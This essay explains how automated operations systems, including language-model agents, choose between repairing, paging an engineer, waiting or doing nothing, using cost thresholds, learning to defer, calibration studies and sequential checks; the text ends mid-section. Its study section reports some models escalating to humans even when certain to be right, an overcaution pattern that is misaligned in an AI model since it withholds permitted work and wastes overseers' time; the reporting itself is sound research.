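# When automated operations systems should act, escalate to a person, wait or do nothing

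## The choices open to an automated operations system

An automated operations system is software that keeps other software running. It reads measurements from live services, looks for signs of trouble and can carry out repairs, such as restarting a program, restoring an earlier version (a rollback) or moving traffic away from a failing machine. Large internet companies have run such systems for about twenty years. *Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) describes one that Microsoft built for services such as search and mail, which controlled clusters of up to tens of thousands of computers. Newer systems use large language models. Google has agents that investigate incidents and in some cases fix them without a person, according to Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services up).

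When an alert arrives, an automated operations system can attempt a repair, pass the matter to a person, wait for more evidence, or leave the service as it is. Each option has drawbacks, including the risk that a repair goes wrong. Choosing among them is therefore a separate problem from working out what has failed, and a system that is good at diagnosis can still choose badly.

### One alert, from detection to repair

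*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces a fault in a payment service. A new release stores objects in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills up, the program keeps stalling while it tries to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout software retries the slow calls, and the added traffic causes more delay. Eventually the service misses its service-level objective (its owners' target for speed or availability), and then the alert goes off.

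Several jobs lie between that alert and a proper repair. Detection establishes that something is abnormal and when it started. Triage means grouping the related alerts into one incident, judging its severity and finding the team that owns it. Localisation ranks the places where the cause may be, which here means tracing the problem back from the checkout to the payment release. Diagnosis explains how the cause produced the problem. Mitigation brings the service back within its target. Afterwards, the team can use what it learned to add a test or monitor, or to improve the runbook, the written procedure for a known problem.

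In this example, a restart may mitigate the problem by reducing the delay for a while, but the faulty release is still in place and memory will start to fill again. A system that checked only whether the delay had dropped would count the restart as a success. A rollback removes the cause, but the incident is not over until the queues of delayed work have drained.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes what an AI agent must do when a similar alert follows a routine release. The agent fetches the recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish between the possible explanations, and proposes a rollback or a shift of traffic. Any change then goes through policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system before it is applied more widely.

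Without such an agent, and often with one, the work falls to the on-call engineer, who must respond when a system raises an urgent alert (a page). Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users touch directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. These times are short because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, and a five-minute response uses more than a third of that.

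After acknowledging the page, the engineer judges how bad the problem is, works on a fix and calls in other teams if needed. Google puts a single engineer on each shift, partly to limit the interruption to the team and partly so that nobody assumes someone else is dealing with the problem. That engineer can also escalate, and Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* mentions passing a page to a colleague when the problem is not well understood. By Google's count, an incident takes about six hours of work on average, including finding the root cause, writing the report and fixing the underlying bugs, so Google limits each twelve-hour shift to two incidents. Some of that work would be needed even if software had made the first repair, so paging a person does not add the full six hours.

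### What each choice costs

An execution action is any step that changes the running system. The time these actions take varies widely. *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* (Shani and Meek, 2009) gives 5 seconds for restarting a service, about 10 minutes for rebooting a machine and about 2 hours for reinstalling its whole software image. The greater harm comes from a wrong action, which can leave the service worse off than doing nothing would have. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), whose system chooses among all four options, gives the examples of a restart that corrupts work in progress and a rollback of a healthy copy that cuts capacity just as demand rises.

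Escalation, which means passing a decision to a person, takes up that person's attention and lets any harm from the fault continue until they respond. Shani and Meek cite an estimate of two weeks for a technician to fix a computer in a Microsoft data centre. That delay is tolerable for one machine among thousands, since Isard expected applications there to survive the loss of even half their computers, but it would be disastrous for a payment service with no spare copy. A system therefore has to estimate the downsides of escalation case by case, as it does for a repair.

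When the system waits, it postpones the decision for a set time to gather evidence, then decides again. Any outage continues in the meantime. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, model the harm from delay as never falling over time and no longer growing after some deadline.

Deliberate inaction, or a no-op, is a decision to leave the system alone after weighing the alternatives. It does no harm if the alert was false or the fault clears by itself. Otherwise, the harm is whatever damage the fault goes on to do. Autopilot lists DoNothing as a recovery action alongside Reboot, ReImage and Replace. If a computer has had no errors for days or weeks and then reports a single application fault, the response may be DoNothing, since the fault may be temporary.

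A system that waits sets a time when it must choose again, while one that deliberately does nothing closes the case until a new alert reopens it. The two look the same from outside because the service keeps running unchanged. Autopilot has a separate timed state, called Probation, for machines whose condition is not yet settled, typically after a repair. A machine that goes long enough without errors returns to Healthy, and one that stays in Probation too long goes back to Failure and is repaired again.

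Confusing the two can cause serious problems. Scerri and colleagues ran software assistants that managed meetings for a research group, and one assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Each postponement followed a rule the assistant had learned and did little harm by itself, but the rule did not account for the total delay, which came to about four hours.

### Handing over a case and asking for approval

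Escalation takes two forms, which differ in how much work moves to the person. In a handover, the engineer takes on the whole case and must diagnose it, choose a remedy and carry it out. CoreSec, the network-diagnosis system in *The Abstention Protocol* (2026), does this when its signals conflict or are insufficient. It names no cause, withholds automatic repair and sends the incident to the on-call engineers with a structured summary.

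In an approval request, the system keeps the case and proposes one action to a person, who accepts or rejects it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a system for security alerts in which software prepares the background and recommends a response, and an administrator decides. The system records the administrator's decision separately from the technical result, so that if an approved action fails because of, say, a firewall error, nobody later mistakes the failure for a refusal. Adobe's alert-handling agents, described in *Agentic Observability* (2026), can restart jobs or clear caches by themselves and get human confirmation "where necessary".

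An approval request should take less of the engineer's time than a handover, but the engineer judges only one option and may never look for a better one. With the leaking payment release, an engineer asked to approve a restart could reasonably agree, see the delay fall and go back to bed with the fault still in place. If the engineer rejects the request, the incident remains unsolved and the system has to choose again with less time left. A handover takes more time at the start but puts someone in charge of the outcome. A single estimate of the time a "human in the loop" needs will be wrong for at least one of the two.

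### Why escalating, waiting and inaction count as actions

In a common design, the automation searches for a repair and hands a case to a person only when no rule matches or confidence falls below a fixed level. Escalation then means that automation has failed, waiting is a timeout, and inaction is the absence of a repair.

Alternatively, a system can compare all the options together, estimate the likely benefit and harm of each, and choose the best. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early example, a program called LookOut. It read a user's email and could open the calendar, ask the user whether to do so, or do nothing, and it chose whichever had the highest expected value for the user. A system that works this way may escalate even when it has a plausible repair ready, because a mistake would do so much damage. It may also let an engineer sleep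 even when it is quite unsure of the cause, because the fault can do little harm before morning.

The meeting assistants show how the leftover design goes wrong. In an early version, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers added a time limit, so that the assistant acted by itself after five minutes without a reply. After one of these timeouts, an assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Neither version compared the harm from waiting longer with the harm from a wrong decision. Scerri and colleagues replaced both with planned sequences, such as giving the person five minutes and then letting the software decide, with the option of moving the meeting to allow more time. They valued each sequence by how good each party's decision was likely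 to be, how likely a reply was by a given moment, how much harm the delay would do and how much disruption moving the meeting would cause.

Simple rules are easy to inspect, and a rule that stops the system from acting when evidence is thin can prevent a lot of damage. According to internal reviews, CoreSec's abstentions cut wrongly triggered repairs by more than 80%. That figure doesn't include the engineers' time or the longer outages in cases where the automatic repair would have worked, which also matter in judging whether abstaining was worthwhile.

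### Costs, probabilities and policies

The system needs a common measure to compare a restart with a phone call, and the usual one is expected cost. An action's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a restart fails one time in ten, a failure costs 50 and a success costs nothing, the expected cost is 5. This is the average over many restarts, each of which costs either 0 or 50.

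The expected cost is accurate only if the probabilities are. Suppose the system is 90% confident in that reboot, but reboots at that level of confidence work only 70% of the time. The expected cost is then 15, three times the estimate. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A system that is right only six times in ten is still well calibrated if it gives its answers 60% confidence, and those probabilities can be used directly in the calculation.

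A policy is a rule that assigns a choice to every situation the system may meet. *Toward Automatic Policy Refinement in Repair Services for Large Distributed Systems*, by Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues at Microsoft, defines it as a function from a machine's state to a repair action. Its examples are to do nothing if the machine is on probation, reboot it if it has rebooted once, and call an operator if it is dead. The paper also ranks the options by cost, from doing nothing, the lowest, to calling human staff, the highest.

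One choice often affects which situation the system faces next. A failed reboot takes ten minutes but also gives the system information about the fault. The standard model for such chains of choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the machine can be in, the actions available, the transition probabilities (the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state), and the cost of each action in each state. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost over the whole chain. This can mean trying a low-cost repair first, even if it will probably fail, as long as the higher-cost repair will still be available afterwards.

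Shani and Meek built such a model for repairing data-centre machines. Each state is the set of faults a machine has, with one state for a healthy machine. The actions include rebooting and reinstalling, and costs are measured in minutes. Monitors sometimes report errors on healthy machines and miss real ones, so the controller cannot observe the true state directly and works with a probability for each state instead. This makes the model a *partially observable* Markov decision process. Calling a technician is an ordinary action, available in every state and certain to succeed, but its cost is huge.

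Two of their simplifying assumptions do not hold for a payment service, where a repair can create a new fault and trouble on one machine can spread to others.

### A payment service at 3 a.m.

In a simple example, a payment service raises an alert at 3 a.m. The automated system's only available repair is a restart, which has a 0.8 probability of fixing the fault. All losses are measured in units equal to one minute of outage.

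- A restart that works costs nothing.
- A wrong restart costs 60, which covers the lost time and any damage it does.
- Paging the on-call engineer costs 10, which covers the delay and the broken night. The page hands over the whole case, and the engineer always finds the fix.

The system may also wait or leave the service alone. The likely consequences of these two choices are not yet known, because they depend on how quickly useful evidence arrives and how often such alerts clear by themselves.

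The example assumes that the 0.8 is well calibrated and that the engineer is infallible, like the technician in Shani and Meek's model, although real engineers make mistakes. The 10 is also partly a judgement, because there is no way to measure how many minutes of outage lost sleep is equivalent to, and the owners of the service have to decide.

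## The cost rule for acting or escalating

When the 3 a.m. alert fires at the payment service, the system should compare the expected cost of a restart with the cost of paging someone. A restart fails one time in five and a failure costs 60, so the expected cost is 12. A page costs 10, so the system should page, even though a restart would probably work.

The same comparison works for any pair of costs. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of escalating (the l stands for labour). If a right action costs nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalation has the lower cost when

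c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

and rearranging this gives the rule:

**escalate when p < 1 − c_l / c_w**

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If the system's probability of being right is below it, the system should escalate. For the payment service, the threshold is 1 − 10/60, or 0.833. The restart has a 0.8 probability of being right, which is slightly below the threshold, so the system should escalate.

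The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a mistake costs twice as much as an escalation, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% at four times the cost, 90% at ten times and 98% at fifty times. A team that requires 90% confidence for every automatic repair is treating every mistake as ten times as costly as an escalation. That ratio is very unlikely to be right for both clearing a cache and rolling back a database.

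The payment service is a close case. If a wrong restart cost 50 instead of 60, the two options would be equal, and below 50 restarting would be better. A wrong choice does the least harm in close cases. Restarting here would cost only 2 units more on average than the better option.

### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn print can make a character ambiguous, and Chow's machine could reject such a character instead of naming it. The paper, which Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints, assigns a cost to each outcome: w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for a misreading. The machine should reject when the probability of its best reading is below

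(w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c)

If a correct reading costs nothing, this equals 1 − c_l / c_w. The extra term is useful for repairs, because even a successful restart interrupts the service. If a successful restart costs 2, the threshold for the payment service rises from 0.833 to 50/58, or about 0.86.

Chow also allowed different mistakes to have different costs, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. The machine then works out the expected cost of each possible answer, and of rejecting, and picks the option with the lowest. A system that can choose between several repairs needs this version of the rule. Suppose the payment service could also roll back its latest release, with a 0.7 probability of success and a cost of 20 if that failed. The rollback's expected cost is 6 (0.3 × 20), so the system should choose it over both the restart and the page, although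 it is less likely to work than the restart.

It can be hard to say how bad a rejection is relative to a mistake. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give the case where the two are measured in different units, as minutes of outage and lost sleep are. They studied two alternatives to assigning costs. An owner can set a maximum error rate for the cases the system handles itself, and the system then handles as many as it can within that limit. Or the owner can set the share of cases the system must handle, and the system makes as few errors on them as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same strategy as Chow's costs, which is to rank cases by expected loss and reject those above a cut-off. An owner who sets either target is therefore also deciding, in effect, how bad a mistake is relative to a rejection. For example,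 a target that puts the cut-off at 90% confidence treats a mistake as ten times as bad as a page.

Oddly, a target can make the system treat equivalent alerts differently. Suppose 100 alerts come in. The best repair is 95% likely to work for 60 of them and 80% likely for the other 40. If the owner accepts an 8% failure rate among the repairs the system attempts, it can handle all of the first group but only 15 of the second. Nothing distinguishes those 15 from the other 25, so the system has to pick them at random.

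### When the engineer can also be wrong

The example so far assumes the engineer always finds the right fix. Suppose instead the engineer finds it 95% of the time, and a wrong fix costs 60 whoever makes it. A page now costs 10 plus 0.05 × 60, or 13. The restart still costs 12, so the system should act.

If h is the probability that the person is right, the rule becomes:

**escalate when p < h − c_l / c_w**

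With h at 0.95, the threshold drops from 0.833 to 0.783, just below the restart's 0.8, so restarting becomes the better choice. Paging would be worthwhile only if the engineer were right at least 96.7% of the time. The answer also depends on how much the engineer's mistakes cost. If they cost 30, perhaps because someone already at the keyboard notices them sooner, a page costs 11.5 and is the better choice again.

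In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name *learning to defer* for systems that take the person's errors into account. Their model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a decision-maker, and it is trained to minimise their combined errors. They proved that Chow's kind of rejection is the special case in which the decision-maker does equally well on every case. In their example, a model is poor at recognising unpigmented melanoma. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising this type, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

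Madras and colleagues tested the idea by training models to predict reoffending by criminal defendants and the health of patients, and to defer some cases to a simulated person. In one test, they reversed 30% of the simulated person's decisions for one group, such as younger defendants, which made the person less accurate overall than the model. The deferring model learned to send fewer cases from that group and more from the group where the person was reliable. The best combinations were more accurate than either the person or an ordinary model alone. So a person who is less accurate on average can still be worth consulting if the system sends them the right cases.

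For on-call work, h should therefore be the engineer's success rate on the cases that the system would escalate, not the engineer's overall success rate. Escalated cases are likely to be harder than average, so an engineer who is right 98% of the time overall may be right much less often on them.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the simplest form of the rule, in which consulting the person has no cost and the system should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. The paper also allows a cost for the person's time, which gives the sum above. If a mistake has a cost of 1, a page has a cost of 1/6 for the engineer's time plus 0.05 for the engineer's errors, or 0.217, compared with 0.2 for the restart.

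Mozannar and Sontag train one model that has "defer" as an additional possible answer. During training, "defer" counts as correct whenever the person got that example right. The model can then learn less about the cases that the person handles well and more about the rest, which matters most when training data is scarce. The more obvious approach is to train the model as usual, estimate separately how often the person is right, and compare the person's accuracy with the model's. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, Mozannar and Sontag's method was right on 70% of images, against 62% for the separate estimates.

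They also used labels from real people, who had sorted small images into ten categories such as cats and horses. A typical person was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, and the model classified 52% of the images by itself at 99.2% accuracy. The separate-estimates method reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone, though it needed the person for only about a fifth of the images. Which method is better depends on how much the person's time costs. The experiment had human labels for only 5,000 images, and the researchers used these to predict where people would err on the other 50,000. An operations team would have to do something similar, because it has engineers' decisions only for the incidents that engineers handled.

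A system can keep its total cost low and still make more mistakes on some groups than on others. Mozannar and Sontag ran a content-moderation test on 24,783 tweets, with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate for all authors. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. When the system chose between the model and the reviewer by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points, even though the reviewer's own gap was only 3. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not produce a significantly smaller gap.

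All of these methods assume that either the system or the engineer makes the decision, as in a handover. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and software, treats human oversight as a different arrangement. Human oversight is closer to an approval request. The engineer's probability of being right, h, may well differ between handovers and approval requests, so a team should measure it separately for each.

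### What miscalibration costs

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that a constant bias in the system's probability estimates has the same effect as shifting the threshold. If the estimates are 10 points too high, applying the correct threshold to them leads to the same decisions as applying a threshold 10 points too low to the true probabilities. The paper also proves that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

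At the payment service, a system with that bias would run any repair with a true probability above 0.733. It would rate the restart at 0.9 and run it, at an expected cost of 12 instead of the 10 for paging someone. If its estimates were 10 points too low, it would page someone about a repair that works 90% of the time, at a cost of 10 instead of 6. The bias doesn't change the decision for alerts far from the threshold, such as those where the repair's true probability is 0.5 or 0.99. It can add at most its size times the cost of a wrong action to the expected cost of one alert, or 0.1 × 60 = 6 here.

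The bias may differ between kinds of cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes several thresholds related to the data classes. An operations team could likewise set a separate threshold for each type of repair. If the estimates run 10 points too high for restarts and 5 points too low for rollbacks, setting the thresholds on the stated probabilities at 0.933 for restarts and 0.783 for rollbacks would correct for both.

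A team can find the bias by comparing predictions with outcomes. If the estimates are sound, the average of 1 − p over the repairs that the system ran should match the share that failed. Relying on the predictions alone is risky. Fukunaga and Kessell tried this in a 1972 paper, also in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, by estimating error rates from examples without known answers. When their system had to learn its probabilities from data, the method underestimated the true error rate.

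### The thresholds that language models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how closely language models follow the rule. They used eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, and gave them prediction tasks drawn from records of real human decisions:

- whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking (119,390 bookings)
- whether the lender LendingClub would approve a loan (20,000 applications)
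- whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic (159,686 comments)
- which of two films a user would rate more highly (from a million ratings on the site MovieLens)

Each test was a conversation in two turns. In the first, the model received a case and an accuracy figure for cases of that kind, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. Supplying the accuracy figure let the researchers separate how sure a model is from how sure it has to be before it acts. They ran 250 cases in each condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length first.

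Every model escalated less as the accuracy figure rose, but their overall escalation rates were very different. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. The last column below applies the cost rule in reverse to show how many times worse than an escalation a mistake would have to be for that threshold to be correct.

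| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

If the line is extended, a threshold above 100% means the model would escalate more than half the time even when its prediction was certain to be right, which no costs could justify.

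The models had no information about costs in these runs, so the other thresholds are not wrong in themselves. But a team that installs one of these models also gets its threshold, probably without knowing what it is. Given a stated 80% chance that a restart would work, GPT-5-mini would usually run it, while GPT-5-nano would usually page someone. Thresholds did not rise or fall consistently with model size. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. A routine model upgrade could therefore change how often engineers get paged, even if nobody changes a setting.

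The straight lines also don't show that, for several models, the escalation rate went up and down erratically as accuracy rose. On a fifth set of cases, moral dilemmas about driverless cars, the models escalated between 68% and 98% of the time, and the accuracy figure made little difference.

To measure calibration, the researchers removed the stated accuracy figure and recorded how often each model escalated. They took the model's estimate of its own accuracy to be the stated figure that had produced the same escalation rate. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 (66%) combinations of model and condition. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

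Averages can be misleading here too. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. At the payment service, a 27-point overestimate would lead the system to run repairs with a true probability of only 0.56, at an expected cost of 26, when paging someone costs 10.

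This indirect measure of confidence assumes that a model without an accuracy figure behaves as if it had one. Some models may instead become more or less cautious when the figure is missing, and the method would record that change as a wrong estimate of accuracy. The models escalated at the wrong rates under either explanation, so the practical conclusion is the same.

### Cost prompts, reasoning and fine-tuning

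A team can try to correct a model's threshold by stating the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added one sentence to the second turn: "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." This makes the correct threshold 75%. They tested two of the models with and without that sentence, and with and without extended reasoning before the answer, and counted how often the models' choices matched the rule.

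| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost sentence only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both reasoning and the cost sentence to make better decisions. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini gained from the cost sentence alone, perhaps because it always does some reasoning, which users cannot switch off. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was on the wrong side of the threshold, although the models were given both the accuracy and the cost ratio.

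Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that spell out the calculation: take the accuracy from the prompt, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The training used three of the four tasks and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases on every task and with every wording of the costs. It scored 100% on the film-rating task, which was left out of training.

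Without the accuracy figure, the same model was right only about 84% of the time on the hotel and loan tasks. It still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it started from a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

That 84% is an average over the cost ratios, and it makes the result look better than it is. When a mistake costs twice as much as an escalation, the threshold is 50%, so any guess between 75% and 85% leads to acting. When it costs fifty times as much, the threshold is 98%, and the same guesses all lead to escalating. The exact value of an invented guess matters only when the threshold is close to it. At a ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right in only 48% to 68% of cases, and the low end of that range is no better than chance. The payment service has a ratio of six and a threshold of 83.3%, which is also within the range of the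 guesses. With a guess of 80% the system would page the engineer, and with a guess of 85% it would restart the service, with no evidence for either.

So the training taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. Real alerts seldom come with an accuracy figure, so a team that wants this performance has to supply one, most naturally from the record of past repairs. If a restart has cleared this alert 160 times out of 200, the system can use 80%. But even with 200 repairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 74% to 86%, which includes the 83.3% threshold. If the true rate is 80%, it would take about 550 repairs to show that it is below the threshold. A fault just introduced by a new release may have no repair record at all.

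The experiment was also simpler than on-call work in some ways. Every task had two possible answers, and the costs were fixed and known, whereas the cost of a page rises when the engineer is already busy. The correct answer was defined as what people had decided, so escalating to a person could never produce a mistake. All eight models are well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026, and since neither size nor family predicted the thresholds, the results are a poor guide to how a newer model would behave. A team can test a newer model by running the same two-turn test on its own alerts.

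### A separate predictor of model error

A team can train a second, simpler model to predict when the first is wrong, instead of relying on the first model's own judgement. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. In their setting, a language model checks posts against a policy and human reviewers take the doubtful ones.

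The second model uses three kinds of evidence. One is the probabilities that the language model assigns to its possible answers, including how far the top answer is ahead of the next. Another is the confidence that the language model states when asked. The third comes from two answers it may give instead of yes or no, which are that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy does not clearly cover the case. Bachar and colleagues trained the second model on cases with known answers, so that it produces a probability that the language model is right. The system then applies a threshold to that probability.

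They tested it with nine language models on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. One measure was how often the predictor scores a randomly chosen correct decision above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the best single signal reached 84% and the predictor reached 93%. For GPT-4o, the figure hardly changed, at just over 90%. Results on the videos were mixed. GPT-4o-mini improved from 84% to 89%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 75% to 68%. The video test contained only 45 errors for each model, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

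The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' pay and the cost of a mistake from lost customers, and concluded that a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake. That sets the threshold at 0.36, so a review is worth its cost only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, they report a cost of $38 with the predictor, $132 with the best single signal and $127 with no review. But their formula counts each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the mistakes and then also subtracts the cost of the mistake from the total.

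About 100 of the 148 items that the predictor escalated were real errors, an estimate calculated from the published figures. If each error counts once, the total cost is roughly $120, only a few per cent less than with no review. The predictor's advantage over the single signal is better supported, since the single signal sent 331 items to reviewers and caught a similar number of errors.

Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the language model to reason step by step raised its confidence without improving its calibration, so they left reasoning out of their main results. This is consistent with the result for Qwen, which escalated less when it reasoned without being told the costs. In these two studies, reasoning helped models weigh a probability against a cost when they had both, but it didn't help them estimate the probability.

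The same approach could work for repairs, but it would need many past incidents as training data. The text predictor learned from about 3,500 decisions with known answers, and a system that carries out 100 repairs a month would take nearly three years to collect that many. Whenever the system escalates, nobody finds out whether its own repair would have worked, so the records would contain the least evidence about repairs that fall below the threshold. The engineer who takes over can provide some of the missing evidence by noting, after the incident, whether the proposed repair would have been the right one.

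## Waiting for more evidence

Before the payment service's automated system wakes anyone at 3 a.m., it could run a check, such as a closer look at the program's memory use. Suppose the check comes back positive in 90% of the cases that a restart would fix and in 20% of the others. The restart has a 0.8 probability of working, so 100 alerts like this one would divide as follows:

| | Check positive | Check negative |
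|---|---|---|
| A restart would work | 72 | 8 |
| A restart would fail | 4 | 16 |

After a positive result, the restart's probability of working is 72/76, or 0.95, which is above the 0.833 threshold. After a negative result, it is 8/24, or 0.33. The system should therefore restart on a positive and page on a negative. Over the 100 alerts, this leads to 4 wrong restarts at 60 each and 24 pages at 10 each, an average cost of 4.8 per alert, compared with 10 for paging immediately.

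The difference, 5.2, is the check's value of information, meaning how much a piece of evidence lowers the expected cost of the decision, before subtracting the cost of obtaining it. The check is worth running if the delay costs less than 5.2, which is a little over five minutes when the service is completely down. Even a perfect check would leave 20 pages per 100 alerts, at an average cost of 2 per alert, so no check on the restart can be worth more than 8.

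The check is valuable only because it can change what the system does. If the system would take the same action whatever the result, the check has no value, however accurate it is. Running the check does not make the restart more likely to work, since the probability averaged over the two results is still 0.8.

### When a check can change the decision

Doctors face a similar choice between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating straight away. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probabilities of disease that separate these options. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the *testing threshold*, treat without testing if it is above the *test-treatment threshold*, and order the test if it is between the two.

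de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas. H is the harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease, and B is the benefit of treating one who does. The test's sensitivity, se, is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, sp, is the share of healthy patients it clears.

- Threshold with no test available: H / (H + B)
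- Testing threshold: (1 − sp)H / ((1 − sp)H + se × B)
- Test-treatment threshold: sp × H / (sp × H + (1 − se)B)

At the payment service, restarting corresponds to treatment, and paging is the alternative. A wrong restart causes a loss 50 greater than a page does, so H is 50. A successful restart avoids the loss of 10 from a page, so B is 10. With no check available, the formula gives a threshold of 0.833, as before. With the check, the other two thresholds are 0.53 and 0.98. If the restart's chance of success starts at 0.5, a positive result raises it only to 0.82, still below 0.833, so the system should page whatever the result.

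These formulas assume that running the check causes no loss. If it causes a loss of 2, the range of probabilities in which it is worth running shrinks to between 0.63 and 0.93, and at a loss of 5.8 the range disappears. As the loss rises, the check remains worth running longest at a probability of 0.833, because it is most valuable where restarting and paging are equally good, even though a wrong choice between them does little harm there.

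The range may be wider than the formulas suggest if the check gives a graded reading, such as the percentage of memory in use. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating such a test as a yes or no understates its usefulness, because the best cut-off depends on the probability before the test. A system that starts at a probability of 0.5 could set a stricter cut-off and restart only on an extreme reading.

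The thresholds also depend on how sick the patient is. De Rooij and colleagues report a South African study in which participants decided whether to test or treat hypothetical patients who had HIV and possibly tuberculosis. Their choices implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient without a test only if the probability of tuberculosis was above 97%. For an unstable patient, the threshold was 23%. An operations team has the same reason to require less evidence when a fault is doing more damage.

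Thresholds set by intuition can be very different from calculated ones. When asked directly, most health workers said they would not treat for tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, but thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment were 2% to 3%. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians may give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they allow. The calculations may also leave out relevant factors such as pressure on scarce resources.

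### Repeated checks and Wald's two boundaries

The system can check again before it decides. After one positive result, restarting has an expected loss of 3.2. A second independent check of the same quality would reduce that to 2.0, so it is worth running if the check itself adds a loss of less than 1.2.

After a negative result, a single further check has no value, because a positive would raise the restart's chance from 0.33 to only 0.69, which is too low to justify a restart. Two positives in a row would raise it to 0.91, which is high enough. Checking again, and then once more if the result is positive, lowers the expected cost by 1.4 before the cost of the checks, so the plan is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 0.95. A system that valued the checks one at a time would overlook this plan.

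The statistician Abraham Wald developed the general method during the Second World War. QuantEcon's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes its origin. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs, and the standard procedure fixed the number of test firings in advance, at 1,000 for example. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem and took it to Wald, who published his solution as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

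Wald's test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which shows how much better one explanation fits the evidence than the other. It starts at 1. At the payment service, each positive check multiplies it by 4.5 (0.9/0.2) and each negative divides it by 8 (0.8/0.1). The system restarts if the ratio reaches an upper boundary A, pages if it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise checks again. To limit the two kinds of error to rates α and β, Wald recommended:

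A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

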